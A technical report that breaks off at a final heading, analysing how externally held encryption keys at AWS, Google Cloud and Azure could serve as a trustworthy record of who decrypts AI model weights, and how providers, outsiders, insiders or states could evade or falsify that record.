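# Externally held encryption keys and access justifications as a record of who decrypts AI model weights in the cloud

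## Encryption keys in the cloud and who holds them

Cloud companies routinely encrypt the data they store for customers, and by default they also keep the keys. To find out who decrypted its data and when, a customer therefore depends on what the cloud company logs and agrees to show. With externally held keys, the customer instead keeps a key in its own system outside the cloud. The cloud company must send that system a request before it can decrypt the data, and the customer can log every request. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure each offer a version of this.

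The log is especially relevant to an AI company (the developer) that rents computing from a cloud company (the provider). The developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights with research know-how, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads and can't be isolated as a single digital artifact. Because weights are files, a thief who copies them has the model, and a reliable log of every decryption would list everyone who had opened them.

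### One file and two keys

The standard way to protect a 4 GB file of model weights is envelope encryption, which means encrypting one key with another. In the procedure that Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes, the software that writes the file generates a new random key, the data key, and encrypts the file with it, preferably using 256-bit AES. It then sends only the data key to a key management service (KMS), the provider's system for storing and using keys. The KMS encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, and returns the result. The software stores the encrypted data key alongside the encrypted file and discards the unencrypted data key.

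To read the file, the software fetches the encrypted file and the encrypted data key, sends the encrypted key to the KMS, gets the plain data key back and decrypts the file. The wrapping key never leaves the KMS, and the file never passes through it. Google Cloud limits each request to its KMS to 64 KiB, which is enough for a 256-bit data key (32 bytes) but not for a file of model weights. Once the software has the plain data key in memory, it can decrypt the file without the KMS.

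Using two keys makes encryption manageable at scale, since one wrapping key can protect any number of data keys. It also makes the KMS the natural place to refuse or log access, because anyone who has only the encrypted file and the encrypted data key must use the KMS to decrypt the data key.

The wrapping key also needs protection, so AWS generates and keeps it inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that performs the encryption itself and never releases the key unencrypted. This prevents people from copying the wrapping key, but anyone whose requests the HSM accepts can still have it decrypt data keys. Security therefore depends on who may send requests and who records them.

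### Four kinds of custody

Providers sell several arrangements under similar names. They come apart on those two points.

| Arrangement | Who can use the wrapping key | Who writes the log of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The provider's services, under the provider's rules | The provider, generally for its own eyes |
| Customer-managed key | The provider's KMS, for callers whom the developer's policy allows | The provider; the developer can read it |
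| Imported key ("bring your own key") | The provider's KMS, working with a copy, for callers whom the developer's policy allows | The provider; the developer can read it |
| "Hold your own key" | The developer's own key service, when the provider sends a request that it accepts | The developer; the provider keeps a separate log |

Provider-managed keys are the default. At Google, they typically protect the data of several customers, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*, and the customer cannot log access to them. AWS does not let customers audit the keys that its services own, and recommends those keys when convenience matters most. With an older type of AWS key, customers can see the policy and the log but cannot change anything. Microsoft calls keys "platform-managed" when Azure alone generates, stores and manages them.

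With a customer-managed key, the developer can decide which accounts may use the key, disable or destroy it, and read a log of its use. At AWS, CloudTrail records the use of keys, including customers' successful operations and some failed ones. But the provider's software both performs the operation and records it. Google Cloud says its KMS performs the cryptographic operation, then queues the audit entry for writing while the response is returned to the caller. This is a sensible design for speed, but it means the key can be used before the audit entry exists.

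With "bring your own key", the developer generates the key on its own premises, imports a copy into AWS and keeps the original. The developer can then prove that the key came from a sound source of randomness. It can also delete AWS's copy at once and import it again later, whereas deleting an ordinary AWS key requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days and is permanent. But AWS still uses the copy inside its own HSMs, and the log is still CloudTrail. The developer also can't rely on the original to decrypt the data outside AWS, because AWS does not support this.

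Only "hold your own key" changes who writes the log. AWS's *External key stores* describes an arrangement in which the wrapping key, here called the external key, sits in a key manager outside AWS. Decryption with that key happens there, and AWS cannot view, create or delete it. The key manager and any software in front of it make up the key service. The developer, or a partner it trusts, can refuse any request and log every operation. However, the developer does not have sole custody. AWS encrypts each data key with a key of its own before the external key adds a second layer, so neither side can decrypt the weights without the other.

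### Reasons to distrust the provider's log

A developer can doubt even an honest provider's log, because logs can fail by accident. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software destroyed some of its customers' security logs for a period of more than two weeks, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft confirms partial loss of security log data on multiple platforms* (2024). The loss affected several products, including Entra (Microsoft's identity service) and Sentinel (which customers use to look for signs of attack).

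Intruders are a greater worry. In the best-documented case, in May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that Microsoft's email service uses to identify its users. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft had not detected the theft of its own key. The State Department raised the alarm because of an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft supplied only to buyers of a premium licence. Standard logs were kept for 30 days, so the break-in may have begun earlier than the published date. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group obtained the key, but nine months later it still did not know how or when this had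 happened.

The failure here was missing logs, not falsified ones, and the log that did exist revealed the intruders. Still, a state had used one of the provider's most sensitive secrets for weeks without the provider noticing, and a developer has no strong reason to assume that an intruder with that kind of access could never reach the logging system too.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report that the security company's chief executive wrote with RAND. It counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Considering four attackers is enough to judge a log of key use, because each has a different relationship to whoever writes the log.

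One possible attacker is an outsider who has stolen the developer's credentials. This attacker does not need to tamper with anything, because the requests look like the developer's own and the log records them under the developer's name.

A cloud provider's employees already work inside its systems. Google Cloud states that none of its employees can access unencrypted customer keys, and that staff need a documented business reason to view even a key's metadata. Google logs this access internally and shares some of the logs with qualifying customers. These controls may well be good, but the developer has to take them on trust, because Google both employs the person under suspicion and keeps the evidence.

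The third attacker is a state that has broken into the provider's systems, as happened in 2023. It may hold the provider's secrets, and it has the skill and motive to remove its traces.

The last case is a court or government that compels the provider, which then reads the data itself, lawfully, and may not be free to say so. US law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires providers to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is located. At a French Senate hearing that PPC Land dates to 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without French consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he added that this had never happened, and that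 Microsoft would have to ask the US authorities for permission before telling the affected customers.

Keys are as exposed to such orders as data. Microsoft gave the FBI the recovery keys to three encrypted laptops under a search warrant in a fraud case in Guam, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026). Those keys were for personal computers, not a cloud KMS, but Microsoft could hand them over because it had them, and the same reason applies to keys in a cloud KMS.

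### Three offers, seven years apart

Google moved first. On 20 November 2019, its product manager Joseph Valente (2019) announced in *Key Access Justifications* that external keys were available in beta, with key managers from five partner companies, and that a feature also called Key Access Justifications would soon enter alpha testing. With this feature, each request from Google's systems for the external key includes an access justification, a code that gives the reason for the request. The initial list of services covered a data warehouse and the disks of virtual machines, but not object storage, where a developer would normally keep saved models.

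AWS (2022) launched its External Key Store on 29 November 2022 and advertised "independent authorization, and audit" outside AWS. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* (2026) announced the last of these services on 7 July 2026. The preview covers all of Azure's public regions, but a customer has to ask its Microsoft account team to switch it on. Neither launch announcement describes anything like Google's access justifications.

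AWS and Microsoft both advise most customers against using externally held keys. AWS expected only a small percentage of customers to use them, and reported that those who had asked for them without a legal need all chose ordinary keys after weighing the burden of operating external ones. Microsoft writes that external keys serve specific regulatory constraints and do not raise baseline security. Both companies have an interest in keeping customers on their own key systems, though the burden they warn of is real. Their advice is also written for customers whose needs differ from an AI developer's. A bank that must keep its keys outside the provider's buildings meets that requirement as soon as the system is installed, while a developer who wants evidence of who decrypted its weights must rely on a longer chain of reasoning.

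### The argument for the record

Call it a key release when the key service accepts a request and removes its layer of encryption from a data key, and call the log that the key service writes of requests and releases the release record. The case for treating that record as proof then has four premises:

1. Nobody can decrypt the stored weights without the external key.
2. Each use of that key leaves an entry that the provider cannot prevent, remove or alter.
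3. The entry truthfully identifies who made the request and why.
4. Nobody can read anything without a new release.

Therefore the release record shows every access to the weights and the reason for it.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold, and providers have made claims close to parts of the argument. According to Valente, Google cannot decrypt a customer's stored data unless the customer agrees, which is premise 1 with a right of refusal added. The same announcement supports the truth of the stated reasons with a commitment by Google to protect their integrity. Premise 3 is therefore weaker than premise 1, because it relies on a promise from the party being observed.

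Valente's claim about visibility was more careful than the conclusion above. The announcement promises that customers can see every request for a key that lets data move from storage into use, but the developer wants to know each time someone reads the weights. The argument relies on Premise 4 to connect the two. Envelope encryption doesn't guarantee that connection, because anyone who holds a data key can decrypt its file repeatedly without requesting the key again.

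The premises also fail in different ways. If premise 1 fails, someone can access the weights without appearing in the record. If premise 2 fails, an empty record doesn't prove that no one accessed the weights. If only premise 3 fails, the developer still learns when and how many releases took place, but not who was behind them. If only premise 4 fails, every entry is genuine, but each may represent one reading of the weights or thousands.

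An example with round numbers shows why that last point matters. Suppose the developer keeps a 2 TB checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) in the provider's object storage, as 500 objects of 4 GB, each with its own data key. A fleet of 1,000 servers runs the model, and each server reads the whole checkpoint when it starts. This is a simplification, because operators usually split a large model across machines so that each loads only a part. Starting the fleet once then requires 500,000 object reads and moves 2 petabytes. If premise 4 were literally true, it would also add 500,000 entries to the release record.

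## How a decryption request reaches a key service run by the customer

Premise 1 is that nobody can decrypt the stored weights without the external key. Testing it requires knowing where each key is while the provider writes, stores and reads back a file. AWS has published the most detail about this, so the test begins with its External Key Store.

### Setting up the key

The developer first creates a 256-bit AES key in a key manager outside AWS. The key manager can be an HSM or ordinary software, and it can run on the developer's premises or in another company's cloud. The developer places a proxy in front of the key manager. AWS's KMS communicates only with this proxy, a program that translates AWS's requests into the key manager's format.

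The developer then registers the external key with KMS by giving its ID. KMS generates a second secret for this registration, called the internal key, and keeps it in HSMs that AWS runs. Every data key that KMS protects under this registration is encrypted twice, once with the internal key and once with the external key.

AWS's specification for the proxy has only four operations: encrypt, decrypt, look up a key's properties and check the system's health. AWS therefore has no command to create, change or destroy an external key.

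KMS can reach the proxy over the public internet or through a private network connection. With the private connection, the developer can run the proxy on machines rented from AWS. This is convenient but puts the software that checks and logs requests inside AWS's data centers. A developer who wants to use the release record as evidence about AWS should run the proxy elsewhere, or at least rely on the log of the key manager behind it.

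### Writing one file

Suppose the developer uploads one of the 4 GB objects that make up its 2 TB checkpoint. The details vary between AWS services, but in the typical case that AWS describes, the following happens:

1. The storage service receives the object and asks KMS for a data key.
2. KMS generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts a copy of it with the internal key.
3. KMS sends the encrypted copy to the proxy, along with the ID of the external key. The plain data key stays in KMS.
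4. The proxy checks that the request carries KMS's signature and passes it to the key manager, which encrypts the copy a second time, with the external key.
5. The doubly encrypted data key travels back to KMS, which hands it to the storage service together with the plain data key.
6. The storage service encrypts the object with the plain data key, destroys the plain data key and stores the doubly encrypted one beside the object.

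If *k* is the data key, the copy that AWS stores is

$$w = \mathrm{Enc}_{\text{external}}(\mathrm{Enc}_{\text{internal}}(k)).$$

An error in step 4 could produce a corrupted copy of the data key, which would make all 4 GB unreadable. Before the storage service discards the plain key, KMS can therefore request a hash of the result from the proxy and compare it with a hash that KMS computes itself.

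### Reading it back

To read the object, the storage service sends *w* to KMS, which forwards it to the proxy. The key manager removes the outer layer of encryption; this step is the key release. KMS receives the result, removes the inner layer and gives the plain data key to the storage service, which decrypts the object and delivers it to the requester.

AWS's layer of encryption is the inner one, so the result that leaves the key manager is still encrypted, even though the specification calls it "plaintext". Neither someone listening on the connection nor a vendor that runs the key manager for the developer learns anything about the data key. As in any envelope encryption, only keys are sent this way, and AWS requires a proxy to handle only 4,300 bytes of encrypted data per request.

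| | Storage service has | AWS's KMS has | Developer's key service has |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the write | The plain object and the plain data key | The plain data key and the internal key | The external key, and the data key under AWS's layer |
| While the object is stored | The encrypted object and the doubly encrypted data key | The internal key | The external key |
| During a read | The plain object and the plain data key | The plain data key and the internal key | The external key, and the data key under AWS's layer |

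### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 describes the middle row of the table, and it is well supported there. AWS has the encrypted object, the doubly encrypted data key and the internal key, but it can't remove the outer layer of encryption without the key service, and guessing a 256-bit key is infeasible. The developer can remove only the outer layer. An attacker who copied AWS's disks would therefore still need the key service, and one who stole every key in the developer's key manager would still need AWS.

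An attacker also can't get around this by registering the same external key under a different AWS account. KMS binds each encrypted data key to an identifier of the internal key it used, so a second registration can't decrypt data keys encrypted under the first.

The other two rows are less reassuring. While a file is being written, AWS's software has both the plain weights and the plain data key, before anyone has asked the key service to decrypt anything. If some part of that software kept a copy of the data key, whoever had that copy could decrypt the stored object years later without the external key. AWS says that its storage services destroy their plain copies after use, except for some that keep them for a while to save time, but the developer cannot check this.

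The developer can test whether reads normally depend on the external key by disconnecting the key service. If reads then fail, the dependence is confirmed, but someone could still have kept a data key from an earlier write.

AWS lets customers who use an external key store encrypt the weights in their own software before upload. The storage service then never receives unencrypted weights. But if the software gets its data key from KMS in the usual way, KMS still generates that key and briefly holds it in plaintext.

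How well an external key protects the weights depends on when an intruder gets in. If a state breaks into AWS a month after the developer uploaded the checkpoint, and AWS deleted the plaintext data keys as promised, the intruder finds only wrapped keys. It must then get the customer's key service to unwrap one or wait until a legitimate read brings a data key into memory. An intruder who was already inside during the upload could have copied the weights then. Similarly, a court order for stored data yields encrypted data, while an order that forces the provider to change its software could capture the weights the next time they are written or read.

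### What one decryption request contains

Whatever the release record can say about a release has to come from the request or from the key service's own observations. AWS's specification includes a worked example of a decryption request, in which the encoded parts can be turned back into readable text:

| Part of the request | Value in AWS's example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| External key ID, in the web address | Chosen by the developer | The external key to use |
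| `awsPrincipalArn` | User Alice, account 123456789012 | The caller |
| `awsSourceVpc` and `awsSourceVpce` | Absent | The private network and endpoint that the call came from, in some cases |
| `kmsKeyArn` | A key in region us-east-2 | The registration in KMS, with its owner's account |
| `kmsOperation` | Decrypt | The command that KMS received |
| `kmsRequestId` | A long unique identifier | The same identifier that appears in CloudTrail, AWS's own log |
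| `kmsViaService` | ebs | The AWS service that called KMS for the customer, here the one that provides disks |
| `ciphertext` | 12 bytes | The data to decrypt, normally a wrapped data key |
| `initializationVector` and `authenticationTag` | 12 and 16 bytes | Values that the key manager produced at encryption and needs again now |
| `additionalAuthenticatedData` | project=nile, department=marketing | Text bound to the data at encryption |
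| `ciphertextMetadata` | key_version=1 | A note from the key manager to itself, of up to 20 bytes |
| `encryptionAlgorithm` | AES_GCM | The method of encryption |

The fields whose names begin with `aws` or `kms` are for auditing and for deciding whether to accept the request. AWS's *Control access to your external key store* gives the example of a proxy that lets a user encrypt but not decrypt with a key. A developer could apply this rule to the account that uploads new checkpoints, since it doesn't need to read old ones. The proxy could also accept a given caller's requests only when they come through a particular AWS service.

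The caller field does not always name a person like Alice. When an AWS service calls KMS on its own behalf, the field contains that service's name or just "AWS Internal". The developer can then see that AWS's software requested use of the key, but not which person, if any, prompted the request.

The operation field shows whether a decryption request came from the KMS command Decrypt or ReEncrypt. ReEncrypt removes a data key's protection under one key and encrypts it again under another, which can be an ordinary key held entirely by AWS. If it is, whoever keeps the re-encrypted copy can have KMS decrypt it as often as they like without contacting the key service. A single ReEncrypt entry can therefore mark the point at which premise 1 stops being true for an object. A developer with no use for ReEncrypt should have its proxy refuse it, which the specification allows.

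None of the fields contains a reason for the request, so version 1 of the specification has nothing comparable to Google's access justifications. AWS leaves open the possibility of adding fields, and mentions one that would identify the software image about to receive the key.

### The entry names a key, and only sometimes a file

The request identifies the external key but has no field for a file name or a storage location. That key may protect one object or a million, so an investigator may not be able to tell from the request which file someone opened.

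The additional authenticated data is the only place where a file's name could appear. AES-GCM encryption ties this text to the encrypted data key, so decryption fails unless the request repeats the text exactly. If the software that wrote the object put the object's name there, each later request for that data key must include the name. AWS's specification allows up to 8,192 bytes, which is enough for a name, but it makes the field optional and doesn't prescribe what goes in it. The developer has to find out what each AWS service puts there before relying on it.

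The customer can also use the request ID to find the matching entry in CloudTrail. The sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* shows the caller, the caller's network address and readable labels such as "Project: Alpha". This helps in an ordinary investigation, but not if someone has tampered with AWS's logs, which was the reason for keeping a separate record.

The developer can learn most of what it needs to know about which weights are being decrypted, without AWS's help, by giving each checkpoint its own external key. KMS already requires different registrations in the same key store to use different external keys. The key ID in the web address then identifies the checkpoint, so 500 entries with that ID are 500 releases for parts of the same model.

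To tell the 500 objects apart, the key service could also log the authentication tag. The developer's key manager produced that tag when it wrapped the data key, and decryption fails without it. The developer could then match each release of a data key to an earlier encryption. If it uploaded the objects one at a time and noted the times, it could also match the release to a particular object. This takes some work, but the match doesn't depend on anything AWS states about the request. AWS forbids a proxy from logging the decrypted result, but the tag reveals nothing secret.

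### Google's version

Google Cloud's External Key Manager also uses double encryption. For each symmetric key, Google Cloud keeps internal key material in its KMS, along with a web address or path that identifies the external key. To encrypt data, Google first uses the internal key material, then sends the result to the external key manager to be encrypted again. Decryption requires both the internal key material and the external key. Here too, a Google storage service has the plain data key when it writes an object, because it needs that key to encrypt the object.

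The connection can run over the internet or a private network. Google offers the internet option in most of its locations, including multi-region ones, but the private option only in single regions.

That choice also affects who can manage the keys. If requests travel over the internet, the developer manages the keys by hand. It creates a key in its key manager, gives its Google Cloud project permission to use the key and then enters a reference to the key in Google's KMS. To replace or destroy a key, the developer must make the change in both places.

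The developer can instead choose coordinated keys if the connection runs over a private network. Google's KMS then sends the key manager requests to create, replace and destroy keys, and can replace them on a schedule. Google can't change the key manager's permissions or its policy on access justifications, and the developer can withdraw Google's right to make these requests. Still, coordinated keys let the provider's systems request changes to external keys, which AWS's four operations don't include. The manual arrangement is easier to reason about for a developer who mainly wants evidence about the provider, because the developer's own staff start every change to a key.

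Google also offers partner-managed key managers, in which a company that Google calls a trusted sovereign partner runs the key manager, creates the keys and sets up the connection. The partner also runs the system that writes the release record. This still keeps the record separate from Google, but the developer has to trust the partner's log instead of Google's. The developer would want to know whether the partner is subject to the same courts as Google, and whether the developer can read the log directly or only on request.

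When Key Access Justifications is switched on, the key manager records the reason code in each request and completes the request only if the developer's policy allows that code.

Google's external key service now covers the storage an AI developer needs. It supports Cloud Storage, Google's object storage, which was missing when Google announced external keys in 2019. It also supports virtual machines' disks, Managed Lustre (a file system for high-performance computing) and Vertex AI (Google's platform for training and running models).

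### Microsoft's version

In Azure, requests to use the external key go through Managed HSM, a cluster of HSMs that Microsoft runs for a single customer. *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*, a guide from the Swiss HSM maker Securosys, describes the path of a request. An Azure service calls Managed HSM, which relays the request to the developer's proxy. The proxy forwards it to the external HSM, and the result returns the same way. As with AWS, the developer can run the proxy itself, even inside Azure, and must create the keys in advance.

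Microsoft calls the interface an open specification, so a developer can buy a proxy, have a partner run one or write its own. Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)* documents a key manager built to version 0.1-preview of the specification. Like AWS's interface, it has four operations: a health check, a lookup of the key's properties, wrapping a data key and unwrapping one. The web address contains the external key's name. The interface accepts both AES and RSA, which encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a private one, whereas AWS's first version accepts only AES. With an RSA key, only unwrapping needs the private key, so the unwrap entries are the ones that matter to the release record.

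Each request also includes a block of context for matching the key manager's log with Managed HSM's. In Eviden's sample health-check call, the block contains a request ID, a correlation ID and the name of the Managed HSM. A log excerpt in Securosys' *Configure Azure* also shows the last two. If unwrap requests contain no more context than this, the developer can't distinguish callers using its own record and has to look them up in Microsoft's log.

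In Eviden's instructions, the developer gives the Managed HSM's identity, and no other, permission to use the key service. A role inside Managed HSM, on Microsoft's side, determines which storage account may use the key. A key service that receives only the Managed HSM's identity can't refuse Alice and accept Bob, as the AWS proxy can.

Azure also seems to lack the inner layer. Microsoft writes that Managed HSM forwards the request to the developer's hardware and returns the result, and neither Microsoft nor the vendors mention a second key on Microsoft's side. This doesn't weaken premise 1 against Microsoft, which still can't unwrap a data key by itself. But without an inner layer, whoever runs the key service can see the keys it unwraps, and a thief with the external key and a copy of the encrypted data needs nothing else from Microsoft to decrypt it. Before signing with a partner-run key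 service, a developer should ask whether there is an inner layer.

The sources leave some doubt about how much of Azure the preview covers. Microsoft and Securosys say it works with Azure services that support customer-managed keys in Managed HSM. Fortanix (2026), another vendor of key managers, writes in a guide updated in September that support starts with Blob Storage, Azure's object storage, and gives instructions only for that. A developer would keep checkpoints in Blob Storage, so support for that service alone would still cover the main case. Fortanix tells customers to confirm after setup that wrap and unwrap operations from Azure appear in the key manager's audit log, which is a sensible first test of any release record.

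### The three services compared

For a record of who decrypts the weights, the most important differences between providers are in what their requests to the key service include. AWS's request identifies the caller but gives no reason, while Google's can include a reason. Azure's sample request includes neither. AWS and Google are nearly identical on premise 1.

| | AWS External Key Store | Google Cloud External Key Manager | Azure Managed HSM with external keys |
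|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the key manager | The developer or a vendor, outside AWS | The developer or a partner, using a product that Google supports | The developer or a partner, outside Microsoft's infrastructure |
| What the provider contacts | A proxy that the developer supplies | The key manager directly | A proxy that the developer or a partner supplies |
| Double encryption | Yes | Yes, for symmetric keys | None described |
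| Provider can request creation or destruction of external keys | No | Only for coordinated keys | No |
| Reason code | No | Yes, with Key Access Justifications | None in the sample request |
| Storage and AI services | Services that support customer-managed symmetric keys | Cloud Storage, disks, Managed Lustre, Vertex AI and many others | Services that support customer-managed keys in Managed HSM, or at first only Blob Storage, according to Fortanix |

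## Who could falsify the record of key releases

Premise 2 is that each use of the external key leaves an entry that the provider cannot prevent, remove or alter. This largely holds if the developer runs the key service outside the provider's cloud and writes each entry before it releases a key. But the developer's own administrators, whom the premise does not cover, can usually edit the release record. This is a problem for a developer worried about insiders and for any auditor who relies on the record.

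### Four kinds of false record

A record can omit a release, include one that never happened, misstate the details of a real one, or attribute it to the wrong party. The table assumes that the developer runs the key service on its own premises and keeps an ordinary log there.

| | Provider | Outsider | Developer's own staff | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted entry | Can't use the external key without the key service | Can break into the key service or steal a copy of the external key | Can switch off logging, delete entries or copy a key that the key manager lets them export | A key that can't leave its HSM, an entry written before each release, and a log that nobody can shorten |
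| Invented entry | Can send a request that no customer made, but the request itself is then real | Can send requests in the provider's name after stealing its credential | Can write any entry they like | A credential that stays secret, and a signature that only the provider can produce |
| Altered entry | Decides what the request contains, but can't change the entry later | Can't change a request on its way without breaking its encryption | Can edit any entry | A signature over the whole request, and a log that nobody can rewrite |
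| Wrong party blamed | Can name any caller | Can use a stolen account | Can use a colleague's account, or forge a request and blame the provider | Truthful caller names, secure accounts, and a signature that only the provider can produce |

The provider has little power over the record itself. It can put any name in the caller field, which is a problem for premise 3, but the key service still logs a request that really arrived.

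Omitting an entry is the most dangerous way to falsify the record, because it can hide a theft completely. Suppose a state has broken into AWS and can use its internal key, and also bribes one of the developer's administrators for a copy of the external key. It can then decrypt the stored weights without contacting the key service. A key manager that is ordinary software may let an administrator export the key, but an HSM that blocks key exports prevents this.

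Entries can also go missing by accident. AWS's specification recommends that the proxy log the details of each request and calls for "appropriate measures" to protect the log's integrity, but it doesn't say that the proxy must write the entry before it answers. If a proxy answers first and crashes before writing the entry, the key release goes unrecorded. The developer should have its key service write the entry first and refuse the request if it can't, even though a full disk could then make the weights temporarily unreadable.

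### How AWS signs its requests

The developer needs to know that a request comes from AWS. When setting up the key store, the developer creates a secret string with at least 256 bits of randomness, installs it in the proxy and gives AWS a copy, which AWS encrypts before storing. AWS's KMS signs every request with this secret.

The method, Signature Version 4, relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the right code. If *b* is the body of the request, *t* the time and *H* the hash function SHA-256, the signature is

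$$\sigma = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(K,\; t \,\|\, \text{scope} \,\|\, H(\text{method} \,\|\, \text{address} \,\|\, \text{headers} \,\|\, H(b))\big).$$

Here ‖ means joining pieces of text, and the scope is the date, the AWS region and the service name. Both sides derive the key *K* from the shared secret and the scope. The proxy computes σ itself and rejects the request if its result differs from the σ it received.

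Because the formula includes *H(b)*, the signature covers the entire body. Changing the caller from Alice to Bob, or replacing one wrapped data key with another, would produce a different σ. The signature also covers the time, and AWS advises proxies to reject requests dated more than five minutes in the past or future, which limits how long someone could reuse a captured request. A reused request would also repeat the original's request ID, which the key service can check for.

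### Why the signature proves little to anyone else

The proxy checks a signature by recomputing it, so the developer can produce any signature that AWS can. Suppose the developer shows a court 500 log entries from a Sunday night, each with a valid signature, as evidence that AWS requested the data keys for a whole checkpoint. AWS could reply that the developer made them up, and the court could not tell from the signatures whether that was true.

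A public-key signature would solve this problem, because AWS would sign with a private key that only it holds, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Version 1 of AWS's interface doesn't offer such signatures.

The same weakness affects the developer's internal investigations, because its security team can't tell from the signature whether AWS or an administrator with access to the secret wrote a request. The entries still have some value as evidence, since a court can also consider network records and testimony. A CloudTrail entry with the same request ID would be especially useful against AWS, because AWS wrote it.

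### What a thief could do with the signing secret

AWS warns that anyone who has the secret can make successful calls to the proxy. If the proxy is on the public internet, someone who steals the secret can do this from anywhere. The thief also fills in the caller field and can claim to be someone else, so a rule that lets Alice encrypt but not decrypt offers no protection.

Double encryption limits the damage, because a thief who also had the wrapped data keys could remove only the outer layer, leaving them encrypted under AWS's inner layer. An intruder who could also use the internal key would get the unencrypted data keys, but each release would still leave an entry in the release record.

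The secret is therefore more useful to most thieves for corrupting the record than for stealing weights. They could hide a real theft among thousands of false entries or make an innocent employee look guilty. AWS recommends that proxies accept two secrets at once so that the developer can replace one without interrupting service.

### The end of client certificates at AWS

Developers used to be able to add a second check, mutual TLS. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the client (here AWS) must also present one, so a thief with the signing secret but not AWS's certificate could not connect.

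AWS has withdrawn this option. A proxy used to create a new external key store after 16 March 2026 must not require a client certificate, and since 15 June 2026 AWS's KMS can't communicate with any proxy that requires one. This is because a Google Chrome rule bars the public certificate authorities that Chrome trusts from issuing certificates for client authentication after 15 June, so AWS's KMS can't get a suitable certificate from Amazon's own public authority.

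The signing secret is now a proxy's only evidence that a request comes from AWS, so it is more important to protect the copies at both ends. A private network connection can be a second barrier, since someone who stole the secret would also have to get into that network. Developers should also check older proxies, because the May 2024 version of AWS's specification still recommended mutual TLS.

The withdrawal makes forgery easier for outsiders, but it makes little difference to an auditor. With a client certificate, AWS signs only the opening of a connection. Both sides then protect the requests with shared keys, so even a saved copy of the connection wouldn't prove which requests AWS sent.

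### How Azure and Google identify themselves

Azure uses mutual TLS, and according to Securosys, Managed HSM and the proxy authenticate each other before the proxy processes any operation. Eviden's key manager takes the name in Azure's client certificate, generally that of the developer's Managed HSM, as the user name. The key manager also has a test setting that bypasses this check, and a developer must not leave it on.

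Microsoft opened its preview three weeks after client certificates stopped working at AWS. The two facts are compatible because Chrome's rule covers only the public certificate authorities that Chrome trusts, so a provider can still use certificates from a private authority.

Neither Microsoft nor these two vendors describes a separate signature over the body of a request. TLS protects the body in transit, but the proxy's log entries are plain text that an administrator could have typed. A stolen credential could also do more harm than at AWS, because Azure seems to have no inner layer of encryption. If so, a thief with the certificate's private key and a wrapped data key would get a usable data key back.

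Google's method is less clear, because Google Cloud's overview of external keys doesn't explain how Google proves that a request came from Google. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Cryptospaces*, a guide from a maker of key managers, tells customers to give the service account of Google's KMS access to their keys and covers how to manage identity providers. This suggests that each request carries a token proving that the caller is that account. Such a token normally doesn't cover the rest of the request. A developer should ask its key manager's vendor whether any signature covers the request body, including the access justification, and whether the key manager keeps that signature.

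### Where the key service and its log run

So far, the provider has had no access to the machines that write the record. This changes if the developer moves parts of the key service into the provider's cloud, where an intruder who controls the provider's servers could interfere with those parts.

| What runs in the provider's cloud | What such an intruder could do | What the developer still has |
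|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Send requests | The full record |
| The log storage | Delete or rewrite entries | Copies or hashes stored elsewhere |
| The proxy | Steal the signing secret, and suppress or change the proxy's entries | The key manager's own log |
| The proxy, the key manager and the log storage | Use the external key and hide it | No independent record |

AWS's *Choose an external key store proxy connectivity option* allows the proxy to run inside AWS. In that case, the key manager's log would still show when and how often the external key was used. But the caller names in the log could be missing or false, because the key manager receives only what the proxy passes on.

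If the key manager also runs inside AWS, premise 1 fails along with premise 2, because the provider's machines then contain both keys. AWS's definition of an external key manager rules this out, but its KMS cannot check where the key manager runs, so the developer has to enforce this rule itself.

AWS suggests that proxies could send performance data, including whether each request succeeded, to its monitoring service CloudWatch, which makes troubleshooting easier. This is sensible as long as the developer keeps the release record somewhere else.

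Holding the keys in a second provider's cloud is a reasonable compromise for a developer without its own data centers. An intruder would then have to break into both companies to read the weights and hide having done so. The separation helps less against a court or government with power over both.

### Comparing the two sides' logs

Each AWS request ID also appears in CloudTrail, so a developer can match the two logs entry by entry, and someone who wants to falsify an event has to change both.

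If CloudTrail shows a successful decryption under an external key but the release record has no entry with the same ID, either the key service failed to log the release or someone deleted the entry, because AWS can't complete the decryption without the key service. A missing entry for a failed operation can have an innocent explanation. For example, AWS may have refused the request before it reached the proxy.

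An ID that appears only in the release record suggests that someone used the signing secret to forge a request or that AWS's log has a gap. The proxy's self-tests could also produce unmatched entries. AWS advises running these tests on a separate test key, because unexplained use of a real key would look suspicious.

The key manager's log is harder to interpret because it also contains operations that the proxy started itself. When KMS requests a hash to confirm that a wrapped data key is intact, AWS recommends that the proxy decrypt the new ciphertext once as a test. Uploading a checkpoint of 500 objects could add 500 decryptions to the key manager's log before anyone has read the weights. A developer who counts decryptions there has to subtract these tests.

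Azure's correlation ID allows the same kind of matching. Google Cloud's audit logs record access justifications, so the developer can compare both the justifications and the times in the two logs.

Matching the two logs only reveals disagreements between them. If a state uses a copied external key and AWS's internal key directly, there may be no entry in either log to compare. Matching also doesn't protect against a dishonest administrator who does the comparison, so the developer should give that job to someone who can't edit the release record.

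### A log that its owner can't rewrite

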